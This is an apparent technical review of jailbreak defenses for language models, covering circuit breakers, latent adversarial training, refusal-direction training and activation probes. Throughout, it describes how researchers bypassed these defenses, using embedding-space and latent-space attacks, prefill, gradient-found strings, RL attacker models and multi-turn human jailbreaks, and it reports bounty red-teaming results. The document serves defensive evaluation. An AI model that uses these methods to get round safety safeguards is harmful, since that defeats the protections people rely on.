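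Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a harmful text gave (3, 4) in the original model and (4, 3) in the new copy. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and the rerouting loss is also 0.96. If training moves the new activation to (4, −3), the vectors are perpendicular and the loss is zero. Moving it on to (−3, −4), the opposite of the original, would lower the similarity to −1, but the loss would stay at zero because the formula counts negative values as zero.

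Suppose also that a harmless text's activation was (1, 2) in the original and is (1.3, 2.4) in the new copy, a distance of 0.5. With α = 10, the weights halfway through training are 7.5 and 2.5, and the total loss is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. At the last step both weights are 5, so the same change in the harmless text's activation adds twice as much to the total.

The later layers use these activations to choose the next word. If the activation that carried a recipe for a poison now points in an unrelated direction, the later layers have little to continue the recipe from, and the answer may turn into nonsense or stop. When Zou and colleagues gave the trained Llama 3 the opening words of a harmful answer, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's before it had written a word of its own. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and the trained model takes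 no more compute to run than the original.

### The original tests

Zou and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion, and tested both on HarmBench. The attack success rate, averaged over plain requests and nine attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Attack | Access needed | Llama 3, before and after | Mistral, before and after |
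|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | Black-box | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Black-box | 8.3% → 0.0% | 77.4% → 6.8% |
| Another language model rewrites the request | Black-box | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| Gibberish string found with gradients | The weights, during the search | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| Prefill attack | Control over the start of the answer | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
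| Embedding-space attack | The weights | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |
| Shifting activations away from refusal | The weights | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |

The models' other abilities barely changed. On MT-Bench, which scores answers in conversation out of 10, Llama went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53.

The circuit breaker set contained no examples of these attacks, so the results support the argument that a defense aimed at harmful answers can work without a list of jailbreaks. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a Mistral model against the gibberish strings. Those strings succeeded slightly less often against that model, 7.8% of the time, but the average success rate across all the attacks was 31.7%.

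The protection still depended on the type of harm. A model that Zou and colleagues trained only on cybercrime gave harmful answers to 4.4% of cybercrime requests under attack, but to 51.2% of requests about chemical and biological weapons and 80.1% of requests for misinformation.

They also compared circuit breakers with probes they had trained on the same data. Across five of the settings, attacks on the original Llama model succeeded 32.6% of the time on average. The rate fell to 9.0% with the simplest probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers, at about the same rate of refusals in ordinary conversation. So a developer could get most of the reduction from a probe, without changing the model, at least against attackers who don't know about the probe.

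They also claimed progress on a problem that designers of image detectors had failed to solve. They applied the method to a version of Mistral that accepts images, and used the model's weights to alter images so that it would answer harmful requests. The attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% on the modified one.

But none of the tests used an attack designed to get past circuit breakers, and Carlini and Wagner's image experiments had shown how misleading tests without one can be. Zou and colleagues had also used a fixed set of earlier attack prompts to choose the method's settings.

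### Attacks on the input vectors

In an embedding-space attack, the attacker changes the input vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any words. This makes gradients much more useful than in attacks on text. The attack requires access to the weights, and it usually succeeds if nothing limits how far the vectors can move.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (July 2024), Schwinn and Geisler suspected that the original attack success rates, 9.6% for Llama and 15.7% for Mistral, were too low. They repeated the attack on the two models that Zou and colleagues had released, using a better search method and a different starting point, and it succeeded on 51.7% of requests to Llama and 57.2% to Mistral. When they also sampled several answers during each search and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful, the rate was 100% for both models.

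The last step gave the attacker more chances as well as a better test, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. But someone who wants a harmful answer can also try several times and keep the best. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 of the answers by hand and found one that the automatic judge had wrongly counted as harmful, though other answers to that request were harmful. Of 20 that the judge had counted as harmless, three were harmful, so the judge's errors probably did not inflate the result.

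Users of a hosted model can't mount this attack, because they can send only text. Zou and colleagues had already called it unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler agreed that it matters mostly for open-weight models. The attack also succeeded on 100% of requests to three models without circuit breakers, so it doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than ordinary safety training.

The reply is right about hosted models, but the claim that the method removes a model's ability to produce harmful answers still fails, because the right input vectors could bring those answers out. The reply also doesn't restore the evidence from the original test. Every string of words corresponds to some sequence of vectors, so a model that withstood all vectors would also withstand all text of the same length. The low rates therefore looked like strong evidence that the models would withstand text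 attacks too. A better search then got through, which removed that evidence but didn't prove that any text would work.

### More refusals and new attack targets

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post published days after the models' release, praised the method but questioned whether it makes models refuse too many harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the Llama model with circuit breakers refused 38.5% of the time, compared with 4% for the same model without them. In the original paper's test on ordinary conversations, the model with circuit breakers had refused only 6.2% of the time.

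Both measurements can be right, because ordinary conversations rarely involve anything alarming, while nearly all OR-Bench prompts do. In the discussion of the post, a co-author gave the example of a user with Covid who could barely breathe and asked for help getting treatment "without breaking the law". The model with circuit breakers refused. A reader replied that it seemed acceptable to refuse some requests that unnecessarily mention illegal activity. That is fair for a few of them, but a model that tends to refuse requests containing certain words would be a nuisance to nurses, lawyers and security researchers.

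The extra refusals also make the robustness figures harder to interpret. Lowering any detector's threshold makes it catch more attacks. If circuit breakers make a model more likely to refuse any request near a dangerous subject, some of the fall in attack success comes from a lower threshold for refusal rather than better separation of harmful and harmless requests. Zou and colleagues did not report how much of the fall came from this.

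*Breaking Circuit Breakers* also tested attacks that use the weights to search for a text prompt. Such a search usually looks for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a certain phrase of agreement. The post reports that the model was moderately vulnerable when the researchers aimed for a different opening, but the evidence is thin because they tried only a few openings on a single request. A commenter objected that a developer could easily add such openings to the training data. One of the post's authors doubted this, because there are so many possible openings and no model had come close to resisting them all.

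The post found the model highly vulnerable to a search guided by internal activations instead of a fixed opening. The resulting prompt was fluent text that could be used without further access to the model's internals. So activations can help attackers who have the weights, as Collu and colleagues later found with their probes. Someone attacking a hosted model, though, would need the prompt to transfer.

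Zou and colleagues tested Cygnet, a stronger version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Every attack except the embedding-space attack had a success rate of 0.0%. According to another commenter on the post, someone had jailbroken Cygnet in three hours.

### Human attackers and automated search

The original tests used only single-turn conversations, with one request and one answer, and Zou and colleagues limited their claims accordingly. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li and colleagues hired experts to attack models through a chat window like ChatGPT's, where they could follow up on each answer. This requires only black-box access and the experts' time. Against four defenses, the experts had a markedly higher success rate than six automated attacks. The published set of successful jailbreaks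 contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or about five prompts each.

The experts also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had undergone RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous subjects. RMU pushes the activations for dangerous text toward a fixed random direction, and Zou and colleagues developed circuit breakers from it. Because the two methods are so similar, this result should worry anyone who relies on either.

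The number of turns an attacker takes to get a harmful answer wouldn't matter if the answer always depended on the same activations. One possible reason more turns help is that a long conversation lets the attacker collect the answer in pieces, each more like ordinary text than like the short, plainly harmful answers in the circuit breaker set.

The most damaging test came in October 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al.) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model will read. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many image defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

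Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers using reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A second language model wrote a prompt, received the defended model's answer and a score, and tried again. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each harmful request, or 160 attempts in total. The attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

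The objection to embedding-space attacks doesn't apply here, because the attacker submitted text and received answers. Needing a score isn't much of an obstacle for an outsider, who could have another model grade the answers.

Circuit breakers may still make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and said they did not aim to study how hard each defense is to break, so their result doesn't show whether circuit breakers made an attack twice as hard or a hundred times as hard. They argue that a defense isn't truly secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for a cryptographer, but a company that hosts a model would also care about anything that slows attackers down. It could notice someone making 160 attempts to get one harmful answer, unless the attacker spread them over many accounts or practiced on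 an open-weight model first.

Nasr and colleagues grouped circuit breakers with defenses trained on examples of known attacks, and blamed the failure on that training. That description fits circuit breakers poorly, because their training set consists of harmful requests and answers rather than jailbreaks, but a similar explanation could still be right. The training reroutes the activations produced by a fixed collection of text, and an attacker can look for prompts that lead to a harmful answer through activations that the collection didn't produce. Nasr and colleagues say that in image classification, only methods that search for the worst attack during training have produced meaningful robustness. Latent adversarial training applies that idea to activations.

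### Changing the activations directly

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, attacked the same Mistral model by editing its activations while it ran, which requires the weights and control of the computer running the model. They explain why removing a single refusal direction often fails. Removing the direction moves an activation only to the point where a probe that predicts refusal is undecided. Their attack moves the activation further, into the region typical of requests that the model answers.

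The table compares its attack success rates with those of older attacks. The ordinary model is a slightly later version of Mistral, so the comparison is approximate.

| Attack | Ordinary Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish string found with gradients | 81.8% | 0.6% |
| Jailbreak template plus automatic search | 90.6% | 1.6% |
| Removing one refusal direction | 81.8% | 8.8% |
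| Removing several refusal directions | 82.4% | 25.8% |
| New attack, two versions | 87.4% and 91.8% | 80.5% and 83.0% |

The first three rows are good evidence for circuit breakers, and they come from researchers who had no stake in the method. Removing the refusal direction does little because the model has a defense that doesn't depend on refusal. The gibberish strings succeeded even less often than in the original tests, where the rate was 11.2%, which shows how much these figures vary with the details of the test.

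The new attack bypassed circuit breakers, but it takes an average of about six hours of searching on one GPU for each model, after which the same settings work for any request. The attack also makes the model less capable while it is active. The Mistral model with circuit breakers normally got 77.0% of the questions right on ARC, a test of school science, but got 64.8% under one version of the attack and 54.2% under the other. These were the largest drops among the 15 models tested. The ordinary Mistral model lost less than four points under either version. Piras and colleagues suspect that circuit breakers make a model's activations more sensitive to interference, but say that their measurements can't establish this. They read every answer that the judge had counted as a success for the more damaging version and found them coherent and relevant.

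Piras and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't apply to hosted models, and that fine-tuning away the safeguards typically takes similar resources and less expertise. Like the embedding-space attack, theirs is mainly useful as evidence that the model can still produce the harmful answers.

### How much of the attack-agnostic claim survives?

Circuit breakers generalize to attacks missing from the training data, as long as those attacks weren't designed with circuit breakers in mind. The original tests and the first rows of the Mistral comparison both support this. This is an improvement on training a model to resist particular jailbreaks, and it would stop many users who copy a prompt from the internet.

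The stronger claim, that the representation behind a harmful answer is independent of the attack, has not held up. If it were true and the rerouting were complete, no attack should have worked, but some did. The model may be able to reach the same harmful answer through different activations, only some of which the training blocked. Or there may be essentially one representation, as Zou and colleagues argued, but 20 minutes of training left enough of it for a determined attacker to use. The second explanation would be better for defenders, because more thorough training might fix the problem. Attack success rates can't distinguish the two, so researchers would have to compare the activations during successful attacks with those of the original model giving the same answers.

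The October 2025 tests also seem to weaken the argument that an attacker has to keep control through every step of an answer. That may be harder than fooling an image classifier once, but the attacker in those tests managed it for every request.

Circuit breakers are a minor obstacle to attackers once a model's weights are public. They are worth adding to a hosted model if the developer can tolerate the extra refusals, because they take little compute to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. The tests covered models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, so it is less certain how well the method works on the much larger models that companies sell.

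A developer that hosts its model could also use circuit breakers to find attackers. Zou and colleagues point out that triggering the circuit breakers changes the activations enough for a probe to detect it. An attacker will probably trigger them many times before succeeding, so the developer could look for accounts that do this repeatedly.

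## Does training against internal perturbations work better?

Circuit breakers learn from a fixed collection of harmful text, whereas adversarial training searches for new attacks while the model trains. This search is slow when the attacks are text. One such method, R2D2, trains a model to refuse requests that carry gibberish strings and keeps updating the strings as the model improves. Each training step takes about 2,566 runs of the model, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning.

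Latent adversarial training searches for a harmful change to the activations instead. Activations, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so the search can follow the gradient directly. A training step then takes about 11 runs.

### Two steps that work against each other

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the problem as

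min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ is the output the developer wants. f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer, so f(xᵢ) is the input's activations at that layer, and g is the rest of the model. θ stands for the weights of both parts. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to produce yᵢ. δᵢ is the change to the activations, ‖δᵢ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed.

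The inner step (the max) keeps the weights fixed and looks for the most damaging δᵢ. The program moves δᵢ a little in the direction that raises the loss, shrinks it if it has grown past ε, and repeats. The outer step (the min) keeps δᵢ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The program then searches again, because the δᵢ it found may no longer be the most damaging one for the new weights.

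Suppose a harmful request produces activations (2, 1), and the rest of the model computes a refusal score by multiplying them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the products. The score is 2, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts to an 88% chance of refusing. With a budget of 1, the worst change is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the activations to (1.4, 0.2) and lowers the chance of refusing to 73%. With a budget of 3, the worst change moves the activations to (0.2, −1.4) and lowers the chance to 27%. A developer who chose a budget of 1 would therefore never train the model on a case where it usually complies with this request.

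### Why this might cover attacks nobody has written

Casper and colleagues argue that a model's hidden layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than its input does. Many different texts might cause a failure through similar changes in a middle layer, so a developer could train against those changes without finding any of the texts. A model that behaved well under every change within the budget would also behave well on every input whose activations fell within it. However, the search for harmful changes can also reach activations that no real input produces, so the model may be trained on cases that never occur.

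Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that small shifts in activations can still trigger unsafe answers in safety-trained models. This suggests that there are harmful perturbations for the search to find.

Casper and colleagues' own evidence was strongest for images. They planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in an image classifier. They then trained it further with latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training, or random changes to its activations, and tested each version on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy on ordinary photos. On a combined measure of the two, it improved the classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier, the advantage was about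 1%.

The results for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights were mixed. With one dataset, latent adversarial training removed trojans better than training on perturbed input vectors did, but with another it did worse. Under some settings, all three kinds of training made a trojan harder to remove. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks.

### Aiming at a particular harm

Casper and colleagues' search is untargeted, meaning that it looks for whatever makes the right answer least likely. A change that produces nonsense would satisfy it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the search look for a specific harmful answer instead. For each harmful request they had a harmful answer r and a refusal c, and the inner step minimizes

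−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

where P is the probability that the model gives an answer while its activations are perturbed. This makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The outer step uses the same formula with r and c swapped, and adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations at four layers, each with its own budget, but only on the tokens of the request.

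They combined this with perturbations of the input vectors, the method from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
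| Prefill attack | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gibberish string found with gradients | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus a gibberish string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The new method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. Training with the new method took 9 times as many runs of the model as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. On Llama 2, the new method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure and used about 1/36 of the GPU time.

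The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from perturbing hidden layers, because training also perturbed the Llama 3 model's input vectors. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the input perturbations separately on Llama 2, and adding hidden-layer perturbations made that model more robust on average. An untargeted search did about as well as a targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

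Sheshadri and colleagues also attacked their Llama 3 model by hand. They found it fairly hard to jailbreak but succeeded with an innocent-sounding question about history, an attack that needs only black-box access and a few minutes. They also estimated that in some cases most of the answers the automatic judge labeled harmful were not, so the other success rates may be exaggerated.

A separate experiment tested what an attacker with access to the weights could do. The researchers trained models to forget dangerous biology and hacking knowledge, then retrained them on just two examples from the forgotten material. This recovered 75% of the lost test performance on average, or 60% if the developer had used latent adversarial training. So latent adversarial training only slightly hinders someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

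### Using the refusal direction as the attack

The inner search uses most of the compute in latent adversarial training. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) replaces this search with the edit that Arditi and colleagues used to switch refusal off. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on some harmful requests during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes the activations.

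They justified the shortcut by examining four jailbreak methods on three models. All four moved activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and restoring the activations' usual component along that direction made the attacks fail. They also compared the direction with 99 random ones, and in the last few layers it was close to the most damaging. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any random direction has little effect. Comparing it with directions found by gradient search would have been a harder test.

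Yu and colleagues then compared the defenses on Llama 3, using the model Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The average in the table covers plain requests and four text-based attacks.

| Training | Average attack success, text | Success after removing the refusal direction | General knowledge (MMLU) | Forward / backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.3% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 0 / 0 |
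| Refusal training | 14.2% | 50.8% | 65.0% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 64.4% | 2,566 / 6 |
| Input vectors perturbed | 8.8% | 36.5% | 65.0% | 11 / 11 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' model | 7.9% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.8% | 10.4% | 65.2% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT was no better than latent adversarial training against text attacks. Its large advantage was against removal of the refusal direction, which is the attack it trained on and one that users of a hosted model can't carry out. For a company, the main benefit of ReFAT is similar protection with about a ninth of the computation and slightly less loss of ability. It also worked on two other models with 7 billion weights, cutting the success rate of attacks with gibberish strings from 63.5% to 16.6% on Mistral and from 61.4% to 11.6% on Gemma.

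Yu and colleagues noticed that the gibberish strings that still worked on their Llama model often pushed it into another language or slang. They had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, so they suggested computing it from more varied requests.

### Retests and newer versions

Sheshadri and colleagues' released model did worse in Yu and colleagues' independent test than in the original one. Gibberish strings succeeded 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, and requests rewritten by another model succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 3.3%. The two teams used different requests and judges, and the original Llama 3 also did worse in Yu and colleagues' test. But even relative to the original Llama 3, the training removed only about a third of the successes by rewriting, compared with almost two-thirds in Sheshadri and colleagues'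 test.

Later researchers mostly tried to make the perturbations more varied. DeepRefusal, a method that Coalson and Hong tested, removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that recomputing the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues did, was unstable, so DeepRefusal uses a direction computed in advance.

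Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that all these methods train on too narrow a range of harmful behavior. Their inner step searches for 64 perturbations at once, without using an example of a harmful answer. It measures the change each perturbation causes in the activations at a later layer and maximizes the nuclear norm of these changes, which increases with both their size and their variety. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but only about 1.4 if they are identical. The 64 perturbations produced role-play, code and answers in other languages as well as plain compliance.

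Chen and colleagues compared their method with four others on three models. They used seven attacks and reported the average StrongREJECT score, an automatic rating of harmful compliance, so their figures are not attack success rates. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Training | Average score, seven attacks | Score when the request is disguised as code | Harmless but alarming requests refused | Average on three ability tests |
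|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| ReFAT | 7.2 | 18.7 | 29.9% | 61.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 6.7 | 19.1 | 32.3% | 62.3% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 6.3 | 19.0 | 27.4% | 63.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1% |

The four older methods gave nearly the same protection. All of them more than halved the average score, but they barely helped when the attacker disguised the request as a programming task. This counts against the hope that perturbing activations protects against attacks nobody has thought of, since this attack was published in 2024 and needs only black-box access. Chen and colleagues' method did much better on it, but they ran the comparison themselves, and nobody else has yet had time to repeat it.

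The clearest drawback is refusals of harmless requests. Yu and colleagues found that Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered 98% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but they tested only 100 such requests. Chen and colleagues used a harder test, OR-Bench. Their method nearly doubled the refusal rate on Llama 3, and the other four raised it by more. On Mistral, the rates stayed below 5%, so the effect depends a lot on the model.

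### What the training can miss

Casper and colleagues say it is difficult to interpret the size of the perturbation budget or choose it in a principled way, and researchers usually try several values and keep the one that works best. Chen and colleagues settled on a strength of 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama 3 and Mistral. On Qwen, weaker perturbations gave much less protection, while stronger ones gave slightly less and led to more refusals of harmless requests. Tuning the budget against known attacks also brings back some of the dependence on those attacks that the method was supposed to remove.

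The inner search may also stop too early or look in the wrong place. Removing the refusal direction from Sheshadri and colleagues' model still produced harmful answers to 45.0% of requests. Anyone with the weights can compute that change by subtracting two averages, but the search never tried it because it applies at every layer and the training perturbed only four. Schwinn and Geisler's attack on circuit breakers had already shown that the result of such a search depends heavily on its details.

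Perhaps the most serious problem is that the budget surrounds the activations of the training requests, and a real attack may produce activations far from them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that models with adversarial training still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it, neither of which takes special skill. Its method therefore uses another type of language model to generate varied, realistic requests and applies perturbations to those. This is the distributional adversarial training in Chen and colleagues' table, where it did only slightly better than the older methods. *MixAT* (2025) combines perturbations with text attacks and reports that training on both makes models more robust than training on either alone, which also suggests that perturbations miss some of what text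 can do.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors to activations, even 64 of them, explores only the area around each request, while real jailbreaks probably lie on a more complicated surface. They and Yu and colleagues both tested with existing automated attacks, not new ones designed to exploit latent adversarial training. Neither team tested attacks by people over several turns, which did far better than automated attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*.

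### Compared with circuit breakers

Circuit breakers redirect harmful activations, while latent adversarial training keeps the model's behavior stable when those activations are perturbed. Circuit-breaker training doesn't specify what the model should write in place of a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training does, usually a refusal, and allows any activations that produce it. It takes more compute because it searches for perturbations during training, but that search may find weaknesses that a fixed set of text would miss. This advantage is hard to see in the results so far, and none of the four main studies here compared the two methods directly. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 refused about 38% of harmless requests after either kind of training, up from 4% in one test and 10% in the other. The evidence about circuit breakers is better, but only because stronger attackers have tried to break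 them.

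## What do probes on a model's activations add in deployment?

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training change a model's weights, so a developer has to retrain the model to use them and then check what else changed. A developer trains an activation probe separately, runs it on activations the model already computes, and can add or replace it without changing the model. Large AI companies have put probes into their products, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind published detailed tests of probes in January 2026.

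### How a probe scores a conversation

A linear probe computes one score for each token:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of the token's activations, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score z into a probability that the conversation is harmful, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%. In Anthropic's probe, a contains the activations from every layer. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

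Running a probe takes very little compute because the model has already computed the activations. A probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small text classifier. Training is harder to make efficient, since the activations for a large set of conversations take up a lot of storage. Kramár and colleagues read only one layer and saved its activations to disk. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer and found it faster to rerun the model than to move that much data.

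To keep one stray score from stopping an answer, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens. In use, it keeps a running average m instead, which requires storing only one number:

new m = α × z + (1 − α) × old m

Suppose α is 1/8 and ordinary tokens score −4. One token that scores 6 raises the running average only to −2.75, but four in a row raise it just above 0.

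Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. Two answers might open with the same harmless introduction to chemistry, but only one might go on to describe a weapon. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm on the introduction. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error in proportion to e^m, where m is its smoothed score. A token that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can treat the introduction as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, most of the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, which is the one that would have stopped the answer. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the most attacks of the versions they compared.

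### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were language models that read text. The company trained them on artificial conversations generated from a written list of what Claude should and shouldn't help with. It reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

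These classifiers examined prompts and answers separately, so attackers could get past them with code names. Anthropic's next version read the answer together with the prompt and cost 50% more to run. To save money, the company then had a small text classifier screen everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The final version, Constitutional Classifiers++, replaces the small text classifier with a probe.

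The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each conversation. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation too. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, and a system with a threshold of 0 would let the answer continue. Because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, Anthropic can set the probe to flag exchanges readily.

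Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a service with 10 million conversations a day would run about 550,000 second checks and refuse 5,000 conversations daily.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the oldest | Production traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
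|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One text classifier for both | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The system with the probe costs about an eighth as much as the one with the small text classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

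The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that system for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two systems that came between it and the probe system both refused less than the probe system. These percentages also count every refused query, harmful or not, so they are not strictly false-alarm rates.

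The version of the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has different headline figures. In it, Cunningham and colleagues present the system without the probe, which refuses 0.036% of traffic, as the production-grade system and treat probes as a further exploration.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic tested each system by offering bounties of up to $35,000 to people who could get the guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system with the probe and found one high-risk vulnerability. This rate of 0.5 per 100,000 attempts was the lowest of the four systems.

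Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they evaluated, but one, two and five vulnerabilities are too few to rank the three newest systems. If the system with the probe had the same rate as the one with the small text classifier (0.9 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts), 198,000 independent attempts would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate of 1.9 per 100,000, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the system with the probe runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the measured rates of all the others.

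The real uncertainty is larger because attempts aren't independent. One person may submit thousands of variations on the same idea, and they all succeed or fail together.

The older comparison is better supported. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. Chance would produce a gap that large in their favor only about 5% of the time. All three read the answer together with the prompt, so the gap is moderate evidence that doing so helps, but it provides little evidence about the probe's effect.

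Nobody in the bounty program found an attack that got the system with the probe to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. This is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the oldest system had only four such attacks in 695,000 attempts, and at that rate a campaign of 198,000 attempts would find none about a third of the time. The bounty program had also found none against the system with the small text classifier, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

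Some differences between the campaigns favored the attackers of the newer systems. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the grading criteria and the old questions to practice on, and paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. The later systems may therefore be better than their rates suggest. The systems also guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little.

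They report another lesson that has nothing to do with classifiers, which is that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks.

### Why a probe and a text classifier miss different attacks

A second detector is useful only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. Using both changes nothing if they miss the same attacks, but if their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. Averaging scores has a similar effect. For example, if a text classifier scores an attack at −1 and a probe scores it at 3, the average is 1.

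Cunningham and colleagues tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks, with each detector adjusted to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. The probe beat the smaller of their two text classifiers and almost matched the larger, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than either alone. They chose the best mixture for each pair of detectors on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

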